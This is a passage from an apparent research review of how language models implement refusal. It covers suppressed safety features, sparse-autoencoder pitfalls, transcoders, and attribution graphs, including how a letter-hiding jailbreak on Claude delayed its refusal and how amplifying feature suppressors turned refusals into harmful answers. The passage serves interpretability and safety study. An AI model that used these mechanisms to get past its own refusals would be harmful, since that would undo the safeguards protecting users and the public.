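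Of the 30 features, 20 became less active. Suppression strength rose for 19 of those 20, but for only two of the ten that became more active. In each model, the tested feature with the highest CAP score lost the most activity: 60% in Qwen3-8B, 33% in Gemma-3-4B-IT and 80% in Qwen3-1.7B. Suppression of these three features rose to 2.3 to 4 times its earlier level. None of the 30 became completely silent. The ten features tested in Gemma-3-4B-IT excluded that model's four highest-scoring features, so the pattern may not hold at the very top of the ranking.

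Some of the fall may come from averaging over longer prompts. Suppose a feature has an activation of 40 on ten tokens of a 20-token request and zero on the rest, so its mean is 20. If the rewrite adds 60 tokens of story, the mean falls by 75%, to 5, even if the feature responds to the request as before. Fiction features active on the added tokens would also raise the measured suppression, even though they are active in a different part of the prompt from the request. In Gemma-2-2B, suppression rose at least threefold for all ten features tested, but only three became less active on the prompt.

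A second experiment avoids this problem by leaving the prompt unchanged. The researchers amplified a feature's suppressors while the model responded to requests it would normally refuse. At the strongest setting, the feature's activity fell by 42% on average and 29% of the refusals turned into harmful answers. Amplifying random active features from the same layers lowered the feature's activity by 6% and changed 5% of the refusals. Random active features are a better control than random features that are mostly at zero.

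Swain and Dutta conclude that suppressing a safety feature is enough to make the model comply. This slightly overstates the result, because the suppressors of one feature probably affect many others. Amplifying the suppressors while holding the feature at its original activation would show how much of the effect depends on that feature.

### Restoring one feature

In Gemma-2-2B, restoring a single silenced feature brought the refusal back for only 27 of 182 jailbreak prompts (15%). Swain and Dutta infer that refusal needs several features at once, so losing any one can break it, but restoring one is seldom enough.

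The choice of features may partly explain the low figure. Judging by the listed activations, only three of the ten features were less active under the jailbreak. Restoring those three worked on 10%, 20% and 25% of prompts. The highest rate, 30%, was for a feature that was more active under the jailbreak, so restoring its original value would have meant lowering it. The three features that were less active still support the conclusion that one feature is rarely enough, but they are weaker evidence for the exact rate.

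A silent feature can therefore matter to an answer without solely determining it. Silent features can also help distinguish refused prompts from benign ones. A simple classifier given the encoder alignment, suppression strength and criticality of the 50 Gemma-2-2B candidates ranked a refused prompt above a benign one 79% of the time, compared with 66% when given only the same features' activations and 50% for guessing. Removing criticality made no difference, so the improvement came from encoder alignment and suppression strength, which can both be measured when a feature is silent.

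Searching by decoder direction is not a reliable substitute. In Qwen3-8B, the highest-scoring features point away from the refusal direction, even though ablating them weakens refusal. A search that starts with features close to the refusal direction, as Yeo and colleagues' does, would probably miss them. Before calling a feature irrelevant to a harmful answer, a researcher should at least check whether it is active on a plainly worded version of the same request.

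### Backups and duplicates

A silent feature can also be a backup. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) found features in two chat models that are inactive on a harmful prompt until other features are removed, and then help the model keep refusing.

Because one feature can back up another, a null result from ablating a single feature is weak evidence that the feature doesn't matter. Suppose either of two features is enough to produce a refusal, and the second becomes active only if the first is missing. Ablating the first changes nothing because the second becomes active, and ablating the second changes nothing because it was already silent. A researcher who tested them separately would conclude that neither matters. The 11 candidates in Gemma-3-4B-IT that changed no refusals could be irrelevant, or they could have backups. The same applies to harmful support,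 where a model might have several ways to continue a harmful answer.

Swain and Dutta suggest that narrow features tend to be more critical because nothing else covers their subject, while several features cover the subject of a broad one. Their measure also favors narrow features because it counts only prompts on which the feature is active. A feature active on 20 refused prompts with a criticality of 0.8 accounts for 16 refusals, while one active on 1,000 with a criticality of 0.49 accounts for 490.

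They also suggest that better-aligned models spread refusal over more features, because ten Qwen3-8B features had an average criticality of 0.36, compared with 0.72 for ten Gemma-2-2B features. But they chose the Gemma features for their high criticality and the Qwen features for their CAP scores, so the two averages are not comparable.

Some duplication comes from the SAE itself. Zhang and Wang found features with nearly identical decoder directions, and more duplication among the features that account for the largest share of total activation. If two such features each carry half of a single refusal signal in the model, ablating one removes only half of it. A backup of the kind Prakash and colleagues describe is part of the model, so it would still exist if someone trained a better SAE.

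### Splitting and absorption

Researchers choose how many features an SAE has. According to Zhang and Wang, an SAE with fewer features than the layer has concepts leaves some concepts out or merges several into one feature. If it has more features than concepts, it produces dead features or represents one concept with several features.

Making an SAE larger can cause feature splitting, in which several narrow features replace a general one. Suppose a small SAE has a single refusal feature, active on 60 refused prompts in a study. A wider SAE might instead have ten features, for declining requests about weapons, medication, hacking and so on, each active on six prompts. A filter that requires a feature to be active on at least ten refused prompts, like Swain and Dutta's, would keep the single feature but reject all ten narrow ones, even though the model is the same.

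Feature absorption is harder to notice. The general feature survives, but stops being active in some of the cases its label covers because a narrower feature has taken over its work there. Sparsity rewards this. Let r and w be directions of length 1 at right angles, and suppose that refusing changes the state as follows:

most refusals: 3r

refusals of weapons requests: 3r + 2w

An SAE with separate features for refusal (r) and weapons (w) needs both to represent a weapons refusal, with activations of 3 and 2. If the decoder of its weapons feature instead points along 3r + 2w, that feature alone can reconstruct the state with an activation of √13, or about 3.6. Both reconstructions are perfect, but training that limits the number of active features or their total activation will favor the second, which has less of both.

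The general refusal feature must then be inactive on weapons refusals. An encoder of r − 1.5w does this by giving 3 on most refusals and 3 − 3 = 0 on weapons refusals. Someone reading the activations would see a refusal feature that misses weapons refusals for no apparent reason. Ablating it would leave weapons refusals intact, which might suggest that the model uses a separate mechanism for them, although its state contains just as much of r as before.

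In this example, absorption would also look like suppression. Any feature that writes w has a negative link to the general refusal feature, so the formula for suppression strength would count it as a suppressor. Absorption probably doesn't explain all of Swain and Dutta's results, since amplifying the suppressors changed the model's answers as well as the features' activations. But when a feature is silent on text that fits its label, the reason may be how the SAE divided up the state. Tian and colleagues found that features in wider SAEs miss more of the text they should match, as one would expect if absorption were common.

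### Random seeds and training text

Two SAEs of the same width can also learn different features. Delisle and Tan report that Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same Llama-3-8B data from different random starting points and found that only about 30% of features recurred. A feature counts as recurring if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with a decoder direction in the other SAE.

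Delisle and Tan's correction for very large activations made the most important features much more stable but did little for the rest. Even with the correction, only 44% to 68% of all features in an SAE recurred. If those rates applied to the 25 features in the REINS audit, eight to 14 would have no close counterpart in a retrained SAE. The audited features are not a random sample, so the true number could be quite different.

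An SAE that lacks a counterpart to another SAE's feature may still represent the same information. Delisle and Tan cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) in which individual features often failed to recur, but the spaces spanned by groups of features largely recurred. Two SAEs could thus represent the same refusal signal with different sets of features. A claim about the whole set might carry over from one SAE to another even when a claim about a single feature does not.

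The training objective also affects whether features recur. The TopK objective scores one large activation and several partly canceling ones the same if the reconstruction is equally good. When Delisle and Tan added a small penalty on total activation to TopK training on GPT-2, the share of the 50 most important features that recurred rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. In the two Gemma 2 models they tested, the share was already 87% and 92% without the penalty. This is reassuring for refusal studies that use Gemma 2, although each study would have to check its own SAE.

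The features an SAE learns depend on its training text. A concept present in one token out of 100,000 contributes a thousand times less to the average reconstruction loss than an equally large one present in one token out of 100, so an SAE trained on text with few refusals may use its features for other concepts. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reports in *understanding and steering llama 3* that it tried several data sets for an SAE on Llama-3-8B and got the most effective features for chat from a collection of chat conversations. Similarly, an SAE trained without the safety data that Ding and colleagues included might lack some of the features on their lists.

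### What the reconstruction leaves out

Even a complete list of an SAE's features leaves out the error term, the part of the state that the SAE does not rebuild. Researchers usually report its size as the share of variance left unexplained, which can be misleading if one direction dominates the variance. If that direction accounts for a share v of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

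unexplained share overall ≈ (1 − v) × unexplained share of everything else

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the dominant direction accounts for about 99.9% of the variance (v). Delisle and Tan's SAEs for this model explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Across the models they tested, this unexplained share ranged from 12% to 33%. Removing the dominant direction before training reduced the error by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B and by less than 5% in the other models.

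The REINS SAEs leave about 11% of the variance unexplained. If half the total variance lay along one well-reconstructed direction, about 22% of the remaining variance would be unexplained. One could test whether the unexplained part matters for refusal by running the model on the SAE's reconstruction alone and counting how many refusals change. Swain and Dutta acknowledge the same limitation for transcoders, whose errors may hide the features they are looking for.

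### Neurons or SAE features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to describe the first, so its features depend on its width, random seed and training text, and its reconstruction leaves an error term. A model's own neurons don't have these problems, because there is only one set of them and their outputs add up exactly to what the MLP contributes. The late-2026 dispute over neurons is therefore relevant to anyone who wants a complete list of what affects refusal.

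The original case for SAEs rested on neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things, but Cammarata argues that researchers misread the main examples. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that the neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape found in both. When Cammarata retrained the image model with later improvements to its architecture, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret.

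Cammarata attributes most remaining mixtures to neurons that grew from one meaning into related ones. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In the image models, small networks had a neuron for cars in general, while larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car. Neurons thus seem to undergo something like feature splitting, but it depends on model size rather than a researcher's choice of SAE.

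Cammarata estimates that 90% of neurons have one main job, but he calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single thing. Christopher Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

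There is some experimental support. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the model's state at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning, because a neuron could still serve unrelated purposes at different times. Tigges and colleagues found that written descriptions of neurons predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron will be active on a passage. But the inactive passages were random text, which is the easiest comparison, and they accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

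There is still a case for SAEs, partly because most SAE work on refusal concerns the residual stream rather than the MLP. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects models to pack extra concepts into the residual stream, where there is more need for compression, but not into MLP neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If that is right, MLP neurons could be readable and the residual stream could still need something like an SAE. The residual stream also contains the attention layers' outputs, which a list of MLP neurons leaves out.

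SAE descriptions are also much shorter than neuron descriptions. inneratom-ai found that models in the Qwen3 family need between 31,000 and 187,000 neurons per token to keep the rise in prediction loss below 2.9%. The 32 REINS SAEs use about 4,100 active features per token for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The comparison is rough, because the SAEs discard part of each state and the two figures do not correspond to the same loss. Both figures also cover everything the model does on a token, and the list for a single behavior can be far shorter. inneratom-ai credits the research lab Transluce with showing that neuron circuits can be both small and faithful to the model.

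For safety work, it is more practical to compare how well each unit detects harm and changes behavior. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons detect harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. It also reports that steering a model with neurons works about as well as trained methods, without any extra training. These results are a good reason to include neurons as a baseline in experiments on refusal features. The baseline would not show whether a neuron recognizes harm or supports it, and a neuron can have backups just as a feature can.

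Steering with a feature or a neuron assumes that its direction has a stable meaning, so that adding more of it produces more of the same effect, but some vectors don't behave this way. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model toward four different tasks when added at four different strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steer toward one task but, when added together, steer toward an unrelated third. He trained these vectors specifically to have these effects, so ordinary features may behave much better. Still, a feature that increases refusal at one strength could do something else at another, and two features that each support harmful answers might not do so together.

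## What a circuit adds to a list of features

A circuit is a set of features together with the causal links that carry their effects from the prompt to the answer. A list without those links can contain both a harm-recognition feature and a refusal feature without showing that one activates the other. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) note in *Circuit Tracing* that "circuit" originally meant part of a network joined by the network's own weights. Many researchers now use the word more loosely for any group of components joined by estimated effects, including in most work on refusal.

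### From sparse feature circuits to transcoders

In 2024, Marks and colleagues built "sparse feature circuits" out of SAE features. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* reports that they found the important features by computing the gradient of a measure of the output with respect to earlier features. For refusal, the measure could be how much more likely "cannot" is than "sure" as the next word. Replacing the output with a later feature in the same calculation gives the link between that feature and an earlier one.

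The MLPs between features make it hard to estimate how strongly one feature affects another. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda) explains that an SAE feature is typically a combination of a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. Suppose a neuron is active only when its input is above zero, and on some prompt its input is −1. The gradient is zero, so the estimated link through this neuron is also zero, even though a feature that raised the input by 3 would activate it. On another prompt, the same link could look strong.

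A transcoder gets around this by replacing the MLP. It takes the MLP's input, computes a few active features, and adds up their decoder directions to imitate the MLP's output. The route from one transcoder feature to a later one then contains no neurons. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

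a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec,k→ℓ a_k

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ holds the feature activations, ŷ_ℓ is the approximation of the MLP output, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Letting features write to several layers keeps circuits short. On a prompt about capital cities, separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features in layer 1.

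When the researchers replaced every MLP in an 18-layer research model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only 50% of test prompts. For each prompt they study, they therefore add the transcoder's errors back and copy the attention patterns from the original model. This reproduces the original output exactly on that prompt, but possibly by a different mechanism.

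### Edges, paths and pruning

The resulting attribution graph has nodes for the active features, the prompt's tokens, the errors and the likeliest next tokens. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s × ∂h_t/∂a_s

where a_s is the source's activation and h_t is the target's input before any threshold. This gradient excludes effects that pass through other features, so the edge is a direct effect. An indirect effect follows a path through several edges, and a feature's total effect is the sum over all its paths:

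effect of s = a_s × Σ_paths (product of the gradients along the path)

Suppose a model receives a request for a phishing email, and the graph has three feature nodes and a fourth node for the score of the word "cannot". The numbers are invented.

| Feature | Activation | Edge to the refusal feature | Edge to "cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email format | 12 | 12 × 0 = 0 | 12 × 0 = 0 |
| Scam request | 2 | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 2 × −0.5 = −1 |
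| Refusal | 3 | – | 3 × 2 = 6 |

The score of "cannot" is 6 − 1 = 5. Suppose the model refuses whenever this score exceeds 3. Although the email feature is by far the most active, ablating it leaves the score at 5 because it has no path to the output. Ablating the scam feature, which is the least active, also turns off the refusal feature, so the score falls to zero and the model answers.

The scam feature's direct effect on "cannot" is −1. It contributes to the refusal through the indirect path, which has an effect of 2 × 1.5 × 2 = 6, so its total effect is 5. The attribution score in REINS would also be 5 if its gradient runs through the whole model, but that total alone does not show that the two paths have opposite effects.

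Real graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts, so researchers prune them. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the sum of all edges into the same target. If A is the resulting matrix, the matrix of influence along paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

In the example, the refusal feature supplies 6/7 of the input to "cannot" and the scam feature supplies 1/7. The scam feature also supplies all of the refusal feature's input, so the scam feature's influence is 1/7 + 6/7 × 1 = 1. The refusal feature's influence is 6/7. The email feature has no influence, so pruning would remove it. The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold.

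Absolute values discard the direction of each effect. A feature that strongly opposes refusal can have the same influence as one that strongly promotes it, so separating harmful support from harm recognition requires the signed edges, not just a ranking by influence.

### Checking a graph by intervention

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so researchers treat it as a hypothesis about the original model and test it by changing features in the original. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in turn on 20 prompts. Influence predicted the change in output best, followed by direct edges and then activation. For pairs of features, influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating one feature on the other's activation. Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *CRaFT* that features selected by their influence in the circuit had more control over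 refusal than features selected by activity.

Some of these tests are easier to pass than they look. With attention patterns fixed, suppressing the scam feature lowers the refusal feature's input almost by definition, because the edge between them is computed from the same weights that the intervention uses. Testing whether "cannot" then becomes less likely is more informative, because that depends on a downstream effect that may not occur in the original model.

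Long chains are harder to confirm. When the researchers perturbed the original and replacement models in the same way, the resulting changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the similarity fell with each layer after that. They also often had to push features well below zero to change an answer. They suspect this is because their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

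### Why Claude refused to write an advertisement

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small commercial model released in October 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt asked for an ad promoting cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Claude will advertise either product alone but refuses to advertise the two together, because mixing them creates a toxic gas. Its refusals usually begin with "I apologize", so the researchers traced the graph back from "I".

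In the graph, features for the words in the prompt activate features for the danger of mixing these cleaners. The danger features feed a group for harmful requests, which also depends on features marking the text as a conversation between a human and an assistant. The harmful-request group activates features for an assistant that should refuse, and these promote the token "I". The assistant and refusal features suppress another group, which represents an assistant warning a user.

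The researchers labeled and grouped the features before testing them, which makes it harder to fit their interpretation to the results. They then suppressed one group at a time in the original model.

| Suppressed group | Result |
|---|---|
| Danger of the mixture | Refusal and warning features became less active, and Claude wrote the advertisement, with a warning later on |
| Harmful requests | Claude did not refuse immediately and wrote something closer to a public safety announcement |
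| Human and assistant context | Claude gave an immediate warning |

The danger features act as harm-recognition features here, but recognizing a danger and recognizing a harmful request seem to be separate steps. Suppressing the harmful-request group stopped Claude from declining, but its answer still reflected the danger.

The warning features show a problem with labeling features by the contexts that activate them. A researcher using this method could easily group warnings and refusals together as "safety language", which is a single category in the REINS scoring rules. In this graph, however, the two compete, and suppressing the features behind the default refusal caused the warning to appear.

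### Connections across many prompts

A graph for one prompt may not apply to others. To look for more general connections, Lindsey and colleagues used the transcoder's weights directly. The basic measure, V_ij, is the dot product of an earlier feature's decoder directions with a later feature's encoder. With millions of features, many pairs have large values of V_ij by accident and are never active together. The researchers therefore weight it by how the features behave on real text:

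weighted connection = V_ij × E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]

If V_ij is 2 and the earlier feature i has an average activation of 3 on the tokens where the later feature j is active (with more weight on the tokens where j is stronger), the connection is 6. If the two features are never active together, the connection is zero.

The researchers traced connections backward from a general harmful-request feature and found earlier features for particular harms, such as assassination and blackmail. These earlier features are mostly active on ordinary text and do not depend on a conversation. Connections forward from the general feature led to refusal features. The researchers also made graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts and found several dozen strongly connected features that were consistently influential when Claude refused. These features formed several loose groups based on their decoder directions,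 which suggests a mechanism more complicated than a single yes-or-no detector.

This resembles what Yeo and colleagues found when they reduced refusal-feature activity by turning down features for specific harms. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns about many kinds of harm from ordinary text, and that later training connects them to a general representation of harmful requests. They found very few refusal features in transcoders trained only on ordinary text, which supports this explanation. If they are right, base models like those in the REINS experiments may have features for particular harms but only weak connections from those features to refusal.

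The weighting can miss suppression that matters for harmful support. If a feature supports harmful answers by keeping a refusal feature inactive, the two would rarely be active together, so the weighted connection between them would be close to zero even though the suppression is strong.

### How a jailbreak delayed a refusal

The second safety case in the paper is a jailbreak that hides the word "bomb" in the initial letters of other words and asks how to make one. Claude wrote the word and began to give instructions, then stopped after one sentence, writing "However, I cannot". When asked directly, it refused at once. In that case, features for bombs combined with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb. These activated features for dangerous weapon requests, then features for harmful requests and refusal.

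The jailbreak kept that chain from starting. Several groups of features each promoted one or two letters of the hidden word, but they did not combine into a representation of "bomb" anywhere in the graph. Claude wrote the word correctly without first representing it, so it had nothing to recognize as harmful.

Writing the word did not trigger a refusal either. Features for explosives and for a request for instructions became active, but two features plausibly related to harmful requests or refusals reached only about 30% and 10% of their levels on the direct request. Lindsey and colleagues guessed that the model had not yet connected the bomb with the request to make something.

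They tested this by activating features on the written word. A feature for bomb-making raised the harmful-request features from 3% to 70% of their level on the direct request, and raised the probability that the next word would be "I", the usual start of a refusal, to 85%. A feature for bombs in general, activated far more strongly, raised the harmful-request features to only 22% and the probability of "I" to 6%. Both features would appear in contexts about bombs and could easily get the same coarse label, but only the one that combines the topic with the request had much effect on refusal.

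Once Claude had written "To make a bomb", the features for making a bomb were about 80% as active as they were on the direct request. From then on, features promoting refusal competed with features promoting the rest of the sentence. The probability of switching to a refusal was about 5% at that point, and it became very small once Claude had started giving instructions, because almost every grammatical continuation continued the list.

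At the end of the sentence, features for starting a new sentence combined with the harmful-request features to promote "However", which had a probability of 59%. Another group of refusal features made "However" less likely and "I" more likely, so two features can both support refusal but have opposite effects on the probability of a particular word.

The researchers tested the new-sentence features by setting them to zero. With attention patterns held fixed, "However" fell to 7% and "I" rose from 12% to 81%, so Claude still refused, but more abruptly. When attention patterns could change, Claude continued with the instructions. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the new-sentence features enable the refusal mainly by changing attention, which their graph does not show even though it includes the features.

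### What attribution graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from these successes. The refusal and jailbreak graphs are therefore good evidence that such mechanisms exist in one model, but weak evidence of how common they are. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open library that other researchers can now use to build graphs. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath report replications and extensions by researchers from five organizations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

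Graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, which is probably their most serious gap. A graph shows what information attention moves from one token to another, but not why the model moved it. When Claude chose "B" in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer to the letter "B" in the prompt but did not show how the model had found the right date. A graph of a refusal could likewise lead back to a word in the request without showing why the model attended to that word.

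*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) looks directly for this missing part among attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. In Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, Frank found a "gate" in a middle layer that starts the process leading from detection to refusal, and later heads that amplify the signal. In all three models, disabling the gate removed most of the contribution of the later heads tested. A simpler screen identified similar candidates in nine other models but did not establish that they do the same job. Frank warns that attribution to the output alone can miss this structure. Like the scam feature in the worked example, the gate matters mostly because of what it triggers.

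A trace also stops at error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace Claude's refusal of a request for malware written in scrambled spelling. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not find out what had activated the refusal features. Transcoders are likely to reconstruct disguised requests badly, and those are the requests safety researchers most want to understand. Even in general, the 30-million-feature transcoder for Claude had a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%.

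Inactive features do not appear in a graph, as Swain and Dutta emphasize in their work on suppressed safety features. Lindsey and colleagues found an example in refusals unrelated to harm. Claude has "can't answer" features that are active by default in conversations and are suppressed by features for familiar people or facts. Claude answered when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented person. A graph of the Jordan answer alone would omit the inactive "can't answer" features. The researchers found them by comparing the two prompts, and the harmless partners in GUISE would allow the same kind of comparison.

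The simplified diagrams also depend on human judgment. Researchers group related features by hand, partly because single features are often too specific. For example, Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. They found no automatic method that could replace grouping by hand. The labels can also be wrong. In arithmetic, where the researchers could check every case, they found many mistakes in the labels they had given features based on ordinary text. They expect the problem to be worse for refusal, which has many subtle variations.

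### The circuit behind a refusal and the circuit behind steering

REINS raises the question of which circuit to explain. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) separates what produces a refusal direction in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from what that direction affects. Its "reconstruction circuit" contains the earlier links that restore the model's normal activity along the direction after a specified disturbance, and its "transmission circuit" contains the later links through which changing the direction affects the output. According to the paper, a circuit that transmits the effect of steering need not explain how the model normally refuses.

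REINS raises two refusal features in the 4B model. Tracing the effect of raising them would explain how the steered model comes to write "I cannot assist with", but it would not show whether the unsteered model uses these features when it refuses on its own. Finding that out would require tracing the 3.7% of GUISE prompts that the unsteered model refuses.

### What a circuit for the REINS features would need

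A circuit account of harmful support would start with what activates the selected features. In the money-laundering case, the features for obtaining drugs might be activated by "gray-market cash", by the request for a detailed guide, or by the model's own agreement to help. If the words about cash were the main input, that would suggest a feature for illicit subject matter. If the input were that subject combined with a request for help, harmful support would fit better, though a harm-recognition feature could have the same inputs. For example, Claude's feature for making a bomb combined a topic with a request, and it promoted refusal.

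The next step is to trace what the harmful-support features affect downstream. They could promote the harmful answer directly, or they could inhibit refusal features, leaving the harmful answer as the most likely one. Suppose that setting the harmful-support features to zero lowers harmful answers from 90% to 50%. If the same experiment lowered them only to 60% when all known refusal features were held at their original activations, then 10 of the 40 points would depend on those refusal features and 30 would not. Ding and colleagues got many safe non-refusals from suppression alone, which suggests that much of the effect does not depend on refusal. Their refusal list has only two features, which is too few to settle this, since other features could carry the same signal.

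The selected features also affect one another. Because they come from separate SAEs for each layer, several of the 12 could represent the same signal at different depths, like the chain of Copenhagen features. Ablating them one at a time and then together would help test this. If each ablation lowers the log probability of the target by 1 but ablating all 12 lowers it by only 4, the features largely duplicate one another. A joint drop of 20 would instead suggest that some act as backups for others.

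REINS raises refusal features only at the start of the answer. An answer that begins with a refusal continues differently, so many harmful-support features might be inactive in the later text even without intervention. An attribution graph explains only one token, so a researcher would need graphs for several points in the answer, including some after the refusal features have returned to normal.

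### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Even a circuit with all these links might explain only a small part of the model's behavior. Three properties help to measure this. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the behavior when researchers neutralize everything outside it. It is complete if it includes everything that contributes to the behavior, including backups. It is minimal if every component is needed. One common way to express faithfulness is

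faithfulness = (c − b) / (m − b)

where m is the result for the full model, b the result with every feature neutralized, and c the result with only the circuit intact. If the full model answers 90% of prompts harmfully, the neutralized model 10% and the circuit alone 74%, faithfulness is 64/80, or 80%.

A completeness test removes the circuit and leaves the rest of the model alone. If the circuit is complete, harmful answers should fall to about 10%. REINS left 26.3% of answers harmful even though it also raised refusal features, so its selected features probably don't include everything that supports harmful answers. Minimality is also doubtful, because REINS selects 12 features for every prompt, whether the answer depends on three or 50. The two properties can also conflict, because a simple minimality test would discard a backup feature that a complete circuit needs.

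Ameisen and colleagues use some of these words differently. Their "completeness score" measures the share of input to a graph's important nodes that comes from features rather than errors, counting pruned nodes as errors. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87 and one with 55 nodes scored 0.70. A high score means the graph accounts for most of the replacement model's computation on that prompt, but the original model could still work differently.

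*SafeEvo* (2026) searches for refusal circuits made of neurons, using conditions close to all three properties. The selected neurons must produce refusals on their own, the remaining neurons must produce harmful answers, and the selection must stay small. The study also compares removing the circuit with removing the same number of random neurons. These requirements are more demanding than listing features that differ between harmful and harmless prompts. However, because the search optimizes for these conditions, meeting them on the prompts used in the search is weak evidence that the model normally refuses this way. The evidence would be stronger if the same circuit worked on new kinds of requests and separate searches found mostly the same neurons.

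The scores also depend on how researchers neutralize the rest of the model. They might set other features to zero, to their average activation, or to their values on a matched harmless prompt. Ameisen and colleagues cite work by Miller and colleagues showing that seemingly minor choices of this kind can greatly change faithfulness scores. For harmful support, the matched prompt is probably the most useful choice, because it keeps the subject and the request for help and removes mainly the harmful aim. Setting everything else to zero could make the model incoherent, and a circuit would then fail the test for reasons unrelated to harm.
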